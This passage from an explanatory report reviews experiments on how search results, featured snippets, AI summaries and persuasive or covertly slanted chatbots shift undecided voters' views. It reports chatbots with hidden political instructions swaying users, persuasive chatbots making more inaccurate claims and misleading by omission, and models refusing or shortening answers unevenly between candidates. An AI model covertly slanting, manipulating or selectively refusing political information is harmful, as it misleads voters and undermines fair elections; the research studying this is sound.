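Participants also answered the same voting question four times in one sitting, with similar material before each repeat, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The control groups answered the same questions and barely changed, so repetition alone cannot explain the results. But they saw balanced material, which contained no hint of an expected answer, so their results don't rule out the effect of such guesses.

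The experiment with Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump is the most relevant to a well-known race. Its participants, in May 2016, were undecided American voters who rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8 out of 10. Three searches of up to 15 minutes each moved 11% of them, on balance, towards the favoured candidate. The gains on the simulated Alexa were much larger, but those participants knew nothing about the candidates and heard direct claims about them, so the results do not prove that voices persuade better than search results.

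A second and a third exposure to biased material therefore strengthen the immediate effect. As with single searches, it is unclear how much of that effect would last until election day.

### Featured snippets above balanced results

Experiments on featured snippets come closer to testing emphasis. In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (2022), Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler asked 96 people in the United Kingdom whether certain medical treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag, worked. Each person answered four questions, each before and after seeing a page of ten search results, half correct and half incorrect. On three of the pages, the first result was a featured snippet.

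A snippet with the wrong answer cut the share of correct responses from 62.5% to 32.3%. One with the right answer raised it from 60.4% to 75.0%. Without a snippet, the share fell slightly, from 69.8% to 65.6%.

Participants had to rate the credibility of every result on the page, so they could not easily ignore the nine other results. The incorrect snippet still influenced them more than those results did. This makes it less likely that snippets work only by stopping people from looking further, although participants may have rated results without considering them carefully, and they could not open the pages.

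The significance tests in this study seem to count each response ten times, once for every search result. The statistic for the wrong snippet (χ² = 225.73) is impossibly large for 96 people. If each response is counted once, the damage from the wrong snippet is still far larger than chance would produce. The benefit of the correct snippet is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.03.

Unlike a medical question, the choice of a candidate usually has no right answer. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, therefore studied matters of opinion: whether students should have to wear uniforms, whether intellectual property rights should exist and whether obesity is a disease. Their preregistered study included only people with neutral or mild views, 182 in all.

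For each topic, the researchers chose four strong results, two on each side. These always filled the first four places on a page of ten, with the two sides alternating down the page. Each participant saw one of the four at the top, in a box with its main answer in bold, and the other three as ordinary results. The page as a whole stayed balanced whichever result was in the box.

On a seven-point scale, people whose snippet supported the statement moved 0.55 points towards it, and people whose snippet opposed it moved 0.28 points away. The gap between the two groups was 0.70 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual changes spread around the average), which is usually considered moderate to large.

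The snippets also seem to have influenced the reasons people gave. Bink and colleagues sorted arguments into seven types, such as moral, economic or practical. Among 99 people who had not used the snippet's type of argument beforehand, 32.3% used it afterwards. The researchers compared this with the rate of about 14% (one in seven) they would expect if every type were equally likely. That benchmark is doubtful because some types suit a topic much better than others. Fairness, for example, comes up naturally in a discussion of school uniforms.

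How much people read may explain why this experiment seems to conflict with the one by Draws and colleagues, in which the order of a balanced list had no clear effect. Only 18% of the participants in the snippet study opened any result, and more than half of the clicks went to the snippet. Most people saw only the text on the results page, and the box made one part of that text more prominent.

The study cannot separate the effect of the box from that of its position, because the boxed result always came first. It also had no group without a snippet. Of the 61 participants who began exactly neutral, 56% changed their view, but no more than about half of those moved in the direction of the snippet. The main result may therefore come more from participants who already leaned one way than from those with no leaning, though the breakdown of neutral participants was exploratory and their number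 was small.

### AI summaries of search results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments with an AI-written answer. The researchers preregistered it and recruited 2,004 US adults in April 2025, matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. The topics were raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food.

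Each participant saw a page of twelve search results about one topic. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral, in random order. One group saw only these results. The other participants also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summary, with instructions to stress either the benefits or the harms.

The summaries drew only on the results already on the page, so they contained no information that the control group lacked, but they selected one side's points and repeated them in a single fluent passage. Each summary omitted the other side, while the page as a whole gave the selected side extra emphasis and exposure.

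People who read about benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than the control group did, and those who read about harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the gap between the two kinds of summary was about half a standard deviation. This gap is the fairer figure to compare with the 0.70 in the snippet study, which also compared opposite sides. The snippet study admitted only people without strong views, which may be one reason for its larger effect.

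The summaries had weaker effects on other outcomes. Xu and colleagues report that the summaries also influenced what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but only those about harms had a statistically significant effect on either. Summaries about benefits mainly shifted attitudes.

Placement mattered less than the presence of a summary. Moving the summary from the middle to the top increased its effect on attitudes by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms. Only the difference for harms was significant by itself, and placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage of the top position to *anchoring*, people's tendency to rely too heavily on the first information they receive. A simpler possibility is that more people read a summary when it is at the top.

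Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who were less familiar with the topic, as search rankings also seem to, and on those who trusted AI more. Familiarity made no clear difference to how summaries about harms affected attitudes. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the page may have influenced those ratings.

This is the best evidence so far that a one-sided AI answer can sway people even when the other side is in plain view, but it has limits as evidence about elections. Nobody could click on the results, and the researchers measured attitudes immediately. Some of the health claims were false, so the summaries did more than select among true facts. Most importantly, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation on a question about raw milk can't be converted into a number of votes, because someone can think slightly better of a candidate and still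 vote for the opponent.

There is little sign that links to sources make readers more cautious. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of displaying sources beside an AI search answer with showing none. A sidebar of sources increased agreement with the claims, while the other three designs had no significant effect. One positive result among several comparisons is weak evidence that sources increase agreement, but it gives no reason to assume that visible sources reduce the influence of a slanted answer.

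### The order of viewpoints inside one answer

No published experiment appears to have varied the order of viewpoints inside a single AI answer while keeping its content the same. *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it studied the order in which people used two media. Its 483 participants read a page of search results with an AI overview and listened to an AI-generated podcast on the same topic. Their attitudes changed more when the podcast came first. The two media differed in style and length, so the result does not show whether the first argument in a paragraph influences readers more than the last.

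The missing experiment would be simple to design. Researchers could give undecided participants the six sentences about Tarrant and Wicks, put Tarrant's strengths first for half and Wicks's first for the other half, and check that everyone read to the end. A spoken version would be worth testing separately, because a listener cannot glance back at an earlier sentence.

Small effects are difficult to detect because they require many participants. If the candidates were roughly level, an experiment would need about 400 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the groups. Detecting a difference of three points, which could still decide a close race, would require about 4,400 people for each version. The largest experiment described in this section had 2,004 participants in total.

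## Experiments with chatbots told to argue for a candidate

Most of the experiments described so far used fixed texts. In two large studies published in December 2025, researchers instead told chatbots to change people's minds in live conversations about real politics. The chatbots often succeeded, mainly by supplying many claims for one side. The choice of facts in an ordinary answer could plausibly influence people too, but neither study tested this directly.

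### Elections in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* in *Nature*. Their American experiment involved 2,306 people before the November 2024 presidential election. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), then chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote about it.

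A chatbot based on GPT-4o received these answers and argued for one of the candidates, chosen at random, over three rounds of messages. The researchers instructed it to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and it could search the web. Afterwards, participants marked the scale again. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, where a chatbot argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where one argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

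None of the three experiments had a group without a persuasive chatbot, so the table shows the difference between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other.

| Election | Participants | Gap on the 100-point scale | Gap in intended votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada | 766 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
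| Poland | 523 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

The Canadian and Polish rows cover only people whose chatbot had the standard instructions. Another 2,359 people in those countries used chatbots with different instructions.

Each gap is the sum of two shifts in opposite directions. If the two Canadian chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved the average participant by about five points, not ten. News reports mostly gave figures for voters who began on the other side and so had more room to move. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, reported a shift of 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters, and The Star's *Studies* (2025) reported shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland.

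Few of these participants were undecided in the sense used here. A smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs comes closer, because it included 193 people whose initial support was between 20 and 80 out of 100. The gap in support between those who talked to a "yes" chatbot and those who talked to a "no" chatbot was 22.7 points, with a confidence interval from 17.0 to 28.5. That is nearly eight times the gap in the presidential race, probably because people had weaker opinions about the measure than about Trump.

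### Preferences and votes

A shift on the preference scale doesn't necessarily change a vote. In the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, as the paper was then called, a referee asked how many people had crossed the midpoint, since a committed supporter can easily move from 100 to 98.

Changes in intended votes are more informative. In the United States, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot that argued for her, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with one that argued for him. In Canada, the corresponding gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

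The American chatbots were also told to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the opponent's. Supporters became slightly more likely to vote, while the discouragement had no clear effect. Some of the new votes may therefore have come from people who already preferred the candidate but had not been sure of voting, rather than from people who changed their minds. All these figures reflect what people said they intended to do, and the researchers did not check how anyone voted.

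*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point and concludes that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". The Canadian and Polish results support that conclusion better than the American ones. A gain of one or two points is larger than the usual effect of an advert, but it took several minutes of conversation with a study participant.

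More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues report that 34% of the effect on candidate preference remained. They got this figure by testing whether the people whose answers had changed most during the first session were still furthest from their starting point, rather than by comparing the two groups.

That pattern can appear even if the conversation had no lasting effect. A person's first answer always differs slightly from their settled opinion, so two later answers will tend to differ from it in the same direction. In the direct comparison, the remaining gap was 26% of the original, too small to distinguish from zero. Lin and colleagues reply, reasonably, that a shrunken effect is hard to detect in a sample of this size. The American experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the conversation had a lasting effect.

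### What made the chatbots persuasive

The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), was much larger and concerned issues instead of candidates. It recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid.

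Persuasive conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had none, and moved those who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position an average of 15.2 points. Because these effects are measured against a control group, they are best compared with half of each gap in the table above.

The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions.

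| What changed | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different further training | 3.5 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

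Personalisation, the most feared of these techniques, had the smallest effect. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one, or for interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but their figures imply that the message alone still moved people by about seven points. That matters for ordinary use because many voters will read one answer and ask nothing further.

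Chatbots told to supply facts were more persuasive than those given any of seven other instructions, including to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. However, the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so something else about those conversations might explain part of the link.

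Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts by telling some chatbots in Canada and Poland to avoid them. One of these chatbots compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and to a gardener. The gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. But the instructions also banned rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking. The experiment therefore shows that chatbots persuade less without reasoned argument, but it cannot separate the effect of facts from that of the reasoning that connects them.

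The chatbots' politeness is weaker evidence about what persuades voters. Nai and Vargiu, who refereed the paper, pointed out that the chatbots were polite and factual because the researchers had instructed them to be.

### More claims, less accuracy

Persuasive chatbots also made more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten under other instructions. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of techniques would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

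The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, an author of both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth, but a chatbot that has to keep producing facts ends up with weaker ones.

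These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not apply to current assistants. The finding about the number of claims is more likely to hold for newer models. Greater accuracy would not remove the problem it raises, because a model with more factual knowledge can also produce more true claims for whichever side it is told to support.

### Does it matter which true facts an answer includes?

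Rand has acknowledged that accurate arguments can still "mislead by omission" (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). In an example from the supplement by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot told a participant that Trump had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare, the US programmes of pensions and health care for older people. The AI fact-checker confirmed the promise but gave the passage 75 out of 100 because the chatbot left out his earlier openness to cuts and his past budget proposals to lower Medicare spending. So the study's accuracy scores partly reflect omissions as well as errors.

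The two studies show that a chatbot arguing for one side persuades more when it supplies more claims, which is an exposure effect. If people respond to the facts in front of them, and the chatbot gives only those that help its side, it is reasonable to infer that the choice of facts should matter more than rhetoric. The studies support only part of this inference, because neither compared a full set of true facts with a partial one. A direct test would show one group all six sentences about Tarrant and Wicks and another group only five, leaving out the one about the library closures.

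Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came close to such a test in a side experiment. They paid users of their own chatbot to discuss social media with it. They instructed the chatbot to present a more positive view of social media to some users and a balanced account of its benefits and harms to the others. Among 2,922 people, those given the positive version became more favourable to social media than the others by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101.

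This is good evidence that a one-sided account changes people's opinions more than a balanced one, and that some of the effect lasts for weeks. The effect is close to the quarter of a standard deviation that Xu and colleagues found for one-sided summaries of search results. But the chatbot wrote its own replies, so the two versions may have differed in tone and accuracy as well as in which facts they included. Opinions about social media may also be easier to change than opinions about a candidate people know, or harder, since nearly everyone has used social media.

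An experiment outside politics suggests that seeing both sides makes people more cautious. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants chose between two answers to a question and then saw which one a language model favoured. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both answers moved about a third less towards its choice than those who saw none. No group saw arguments for only one answer, so the experiment does not measure the harm of leaving a side out.

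*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) examines what models write instead of what readers believe. For each of 160 invented scenarios, it gave 12 models or model versions the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable. In one condition, the model had to write a neutral summary. In the other, it worked for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up.

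Telling a model to argue for a candidate hardly ever led it to drop a fact. Even in the worst case, the balance between favourable and unfavourable facts shifted by less than a tenth of one fact per answer. The order of facts changed more. In the most affected model, favourable facts moved ahead of unfavourable ones in about 17% of the possible pairs, on balance. Wording changed the most. A typical example would be describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

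These results are reassuring about omission only when someone has already chosen the facts. A model can easily include all the facts if it is given six, but to answer an open question about a senator it has to choose a handful from hundreds. The experiment by Giannouris and colleagues did not test how models make that choice.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examined which facts from a news article survived a discussion among several AI models. When fewer facts survived, those that remained were more likely to mislead, though the correlation was modest (−0.305). Losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence could make the rest misleading even when much of the article survived. The study used a written test prompt to judge what was misleading, rather than checking whether readers had formed false beliefs.

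There is decent evidence that one-sided accounts persuade people and that selected true facts can mislead them. Researchers don't yet know how many undecided voters would choose differently because an answer left out one relevant fact.

### From advocacy to an ordinary answer

An ordinary answer would probably have a smaller effect than these conversations. The chatbots had instructions to persuade, and they kept returning to one candidate or position for several minutes, which is far more than giving Tarrant two extra sentences. The participants had also agreed to take part, and no rival campaign was there to answer each point. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to sustain long political discussions may be the main limit on AI persuasion outside a survey.

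Velez and colleagues confirmed that a chatbot's influence depends heavily on the setting. One openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments when the subject came up. This comparison is less relevant to voters who ask about an election, because they raise the subject themselves.

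Other features of the experiments could make the measured effects too small. Participants could see that the chatbot was taking a side, and some will have discounted what it told them. It is less clear whether they expected this beforehand. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the Nature study, states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the chatbot was "neutral and non-judgemental" and explained its real instructions only afterwards. Even so, three rounds of praise for one candidate would have made its purpose fairly obvious.

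Chatbots are less persuasive when people are warned about them first. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers used ChatGPT to try to correct 2,144 people's misconceptions about economics. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When the researchers first told people that the chatbot was politically biased, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a general warning before the conversation offers some protection.

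A voter who asks an assistant for a neutral comparison gets no such warning and may see no sign of a slant. That voter has also chosen to consult the assistant and probably trusts it more than the average survey participant does. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

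## Experiments with chatbots that inform voters or carry a hidden slant

Most people who ask an assistant about an election want information and expect a fair answer. Some researchers have simulated this situation using chatbots with a hidden political slant, and others using chatbots they made as balanced as they could.

The slanted chatbots shifted opinions. People learned a good deal from the balanced ones, but average support for a party or ballot measure hardly changed. The slant explains part of this difference, and the choice of topics and comparison groups may explain the rest.

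### Chatbots with an undisclosed slant

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans do two tasks with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and told participants only that they would be working with an AI language model.

In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, one that liberals usually support and one that conservatives usually support. They then had at least three exchanges with the chatbot and gave their opinions again. Most treated it like a search engine, and participants asked what the topic was in 81% of the opening messages.

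On the conservative topic, the liberal chatbot lowered support in both parties compared with the neutral one, and the conservative chatbot raised it among Democrats. On the liberal topic, the conservative chatbot lowered support in both parties. The liberal chatbot made no further difference, apparently because the neutral one had already moved both parties towards the liberal position. So even a chatbot instructed to be neutral changed opinions on a topic people knew little about. The model may have leaned left, or people may have liked the policy once they knew what it was.

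In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They drafted a budget, received the chatbot's feedback and discussed it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot moved about 8 percentage points of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans, and Republicans with the liberal chatbot moved about as much in the opposite direction. Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, so this task was closer to asking for advice than looking something up.

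Noticing the slant did not clearly protect people from it. When the researchers asked directly, about two-thirds of people with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but their opinions moved about as much as the others'. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest protective effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* suggests that a warning before the conversation may work better than noticing the slant during it. People who said they knew more than most about AI seemed slightly less influenced, but only one of several comparisons was significant at the usual 5% level.

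Fisher and colleagues also had GPT-4 classify the budget conversations. The slanted chatbots used persuasive techniques, such as loaded language and appeals to fear, about as often as the neutral one, but the chatbots stressed different aspects of the budget. Emphasis is therefore a plausible cause of the shifts, although the experiment did not vary it separately from the rest of what the chatbots wrote.

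*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar experiment with AI search answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. Answers slanted for or against the system strongly affected attitudes, and flattering the user had a separate, smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already heard of ranked-choice voting, which fits the earlier evidence that slant matters most when people know little. People who trusted AI more were less swayed by the slanted answers, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found in Canada, so trust in AI does not yet reliably predict who is vulnerable.

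### Framing and defence spending

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans to rate, on an eight-point scale, whether US defence spending should fall or rise. Each participant then had at least six exchanges with a chatbot that favoured cuts, favoured increases or stayed neutral, and gave a second rating. To test framing alone, the researchers meant all three chatbots to give the same accurate facts and differ only in the values they appealed to.

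Average support for spending fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that favoured cuts, fell by 0.25 with the neutral one and rose by 0.18 with the one that favoured increases. The effects of the two slanted chatbots differed by a little over half a standard deviation, close to the difference Xu and colleagues found between opposite summaries of search results. The effect of the chatbot that favoured cuts did not differ significantly from that of the neutral one, so the evidence that slant mattered comes mainly from the chatbot that favoured increases.

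The experiment is better described as a small test of covert persuasion than as a test of framing, which it did not isolate. Both slanted chatbots had instructions to "persuasively convince the user" and to appeal to fiscal conservatism, one by stressing lower deficits and the other by defending essential spending. They also wrote their own replies, so they are unlikely to have given identical facts.

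Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which some people moved away from the chatbot's side. They count a third of conservatives as resisting the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals as resisting the one that favoured increases. The liberals they counted seem not to have changed their answers at all. People also change their answers for reasons other than a chatbot's slant, so the useful comparison is with people of the same politics who talked to the neutral chatbot.

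| Participants and chatbot | Raised their rating | Lowered it | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 conservatives, chatbot for cuts | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| 35 conservatives, neutral chatbot | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| 62 liberals, chatbot for increases | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| 68 liberals, neutral chatbot | 13% | 13% | 74% |

Among conservatives, 12 people raised their rating after hearing the case for cuts, and 9 did so after a neutral conversation. Liberals were no more likely to lower their rating after hearing the case for increases, and much more likely to raise it. Some participants argued with the chatbot and held to their position, but these numbers are weak evidence that an unwelcome slant moves people in the opposite direction. The analysis may miss the most annoyed participants because it excludes 178 of the 514 recruits, including those who stopped before six exchanges.

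### Models without instructions to take a side

An assistant can also lean to one side without being instructed to. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied this while Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic candidate for US president. They asked 18 models 270 questions about Biden's and Donald Trump's policies, ten times each. The models refused more often and gave shorter answers when an answer would have hurt Biden or helped Trump.

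| Question | Refusals, Biden | Refusals, Trump | Average words, Biden | Average words, Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effects of his policies | 15.8% | 21.0% | 170 | 147 |
| Negative effects of his policies | 35.6% | 16.9% | 144 | 165 |

Potter and colleagues then had 695 registered voters hold five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed the models to discuss the two candidates' policies, not to persuade. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 points between the candidates to show which way they leaned. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. His lead in votes grew more, from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, because the researchers counted any uneven split as a vote for the candidate with more points. Of the participants who began with an even split, 24.3% moved towards Biden.

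A control group of 240 people wrote down their own thoughts about the candidates instead. Compared with them, people who talked to a model moved 1.5 to 2.3 points towards Biden, depending on the model. This comparison covers all participants together, so the 24.3% may include some undecided people who would have made up their minds anyway.

All three models favoured Biden. Without one that favoured Trump, the experiment cannot show whether the slant swayed people or whether any informative discussion of policy would have helped Biden.

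Llama 3, whose replies favoured Biden most, moved evenly split participants by 7 points but Trump supporters by only 0.8. GPT-4, whose replies favoured Biden least, had no clear effect on evenly split participants but moved Trump supporters by 3.3 points. These differences suggest that an obvious slant may persuade undecided people but put off opponents. The subgroups are small, though, and the models are more than two years old.

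A larger experiment with newer models found no effect when they had no side to argue. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers picked the models whose answers to survey questions were the most liberal and the most conservative, including Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Every participant considered all four topics and got one of the following for each, drawn at random every time:

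- a three-minute conversation with a model told to argue for its side;
- a conversation with the same model, told only to stay on topic and behave naturally;
- a conversation with a chatbot told to present both sides;
- no conversation.

Models told to argue for a side moved participants 10.6 percentage points further towards that side than models not told to argue. Models without that instruction had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and neither did the chatbot that presented both sides. The result for models not told to argue rules out any effect large enough to meet the researchers' predefined threshold for a meaningful effect, but not a shift of about one point, which could matter in a close race.

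The study also does not show that an unrequested slant is harmless. Only half of the conversations with models that had not been asked to slant their answers ended on the side that the model's survey answers predicted, which is no better than chance. A model's lean on a survey may largely disappear when it explains an issue. The study also concerned policies, not candidates, so it does not directly contradict Potter and colleagues. But its results make it risky to infer from a model's survey answers that the model will sway its users.

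Velez and colleagues found that a hidden slant can also have little effect even when people encounter it repeatedly over eight weeks of everyday chatbot use. However, their participants were an unusual group. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

### Chatbots built to inform voters

A voting advice application is normally a questionnaire that compares a voter's answers with party positions and ranks the parties. Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues built a chatbot version that discusses the issues each user cares about. It draws on party platforms, speeches and voter guides through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program first finds relevant passages in the documents and the model then bases its answer on them.

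The team tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 people under 35 who had no party affiliation, as Macdonald (2026) reported for the university's news service. Participants' knowledge of party positions rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on others. Their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an early version of the team's paper, also reports weaker effects on votes and party evaluations than on knowledge.

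Sevi suggests that American politics is so polarised that young people may not want to align with a party even when they know more about it. She plans to repeat the study in Canada, where she thinks party identification might rise.

Another team built a chatbot on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of elections, and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. The comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that users found the chatbot's information unbiased, felt warmer towards supporters of the other party and were more inclined to vote. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, they also chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely than the comparison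 group's choices did.

The third chatbot answered questions about ballot measures. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters about four weeks before the November 2024 election and assigned each a proposition on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could question the chatbot, which drew only on the state's official voter guide, and the other half could read the relevant part of the guide.

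The chatbot group did 18% better on detailed questions, whose answers came later in the guide, and answered them about 10% faster. The two groups did equally well on basic questions, which the opening text answered. So some readers miss what comes later even in an official, balanced document, as they do with search results. People with the chatbot were also about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer.

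The advantage was gone a week later, when the groups scored the same on a similar quiz taken without either source. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on the share voting yes, but the estimate for yes votes was imprecise. That estimate also compares two balanced sources with the same content, so it cannot show how much either changed votes compared with no information.

### A British comparison with web search

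Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, asked in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* whether chatbots leave people worse informed than search engines do. They first surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the July 2024 general election. Among those who used chatbots, 32% had used them to research current affairs or political issues in the run-up to the vote, equal to 13% of all eligible voters. This 13% is not directly comparable with the 8% of American adults in the 2026 Pew survey, because the British question covered current affairs in general.

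The researchers then asked 1,147 people to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral, and the others used a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false claims before and after their research. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the chatbot users finished slightly faster.

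The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. The results support this for the models and topics tested, but not quite as strongly as the paper suggests. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that on both sides. The overall benefit of doing research was 0.26 on the same scale, so the data are still consistent with a noticeable difference in either direction.

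In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told some chatbots to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing beliefs. Neither instruction changed how well people learned to separate true claims from false ones. Persuasion may still have worked, because the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side and the reported comparison does not account for which side, so shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

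### Why slanted chatbots shift average opinion more

Two studies, one by Fisher and colleagues and one by Aldahoul and colleagues, tested slanted and balanced chatbots on the same topics. In both, chatbots told to take a side generally moved people further towards that side than balanced chatbots did. Because the topics were the same, the difference must be due at least partly to the slant or to something that came with it.

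An average can also hide many individual changes. Suppose 100 undecided residents read the balanced answer about Tarrant and Wicks. Fifteen switch to Tarrant because they want more buses, and fifteen switch to Wicks because they are angry about the libraries. Support for each candidate stays level, although 30 people have changed their minds. If the answer leaves out the library closures, nobody switches to Wicks and Tarrant gains. The alternating search results described earlier worked in the same way. Many participants in Sevi's experiments could therefore have changed their party preference even though the average changed little.

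The two groups of studies also differ in ways other than balance. Fisher and colleagues chose topics that few people had opinions about, while Sevi's team asked about parties that most Americans have known all their lives. The voter guide, BallotBot and British experiments compared a chatbot with another source of information, so they measured only the difference between the two. Wise and colleagues compared chatbots pushing in opposite directions, which roughly doubles the apparent effect.

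A chatbot instructed to take a side may select different facts, but it may also make more claims, sound more certain or give a recommendation. These experiments therefore cannot show how much of the effect comes from the selection of facts alone.

### Learning and other kinds of influence

A change of mind is not evidence of harm. A resident who uses the library every week and chooses Wicks after reading about the closures has learned something relevant and acted on it. An assistant that never changed anyone's choice would do little to help undecided voters.

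Chatbots can also influence voters without teaching them anything about the candidates. In the ranked-choice voting experiment, flattery changed attitudes separately from the slant of the information. Voters can also follow a recommendation simply because a computer made it.

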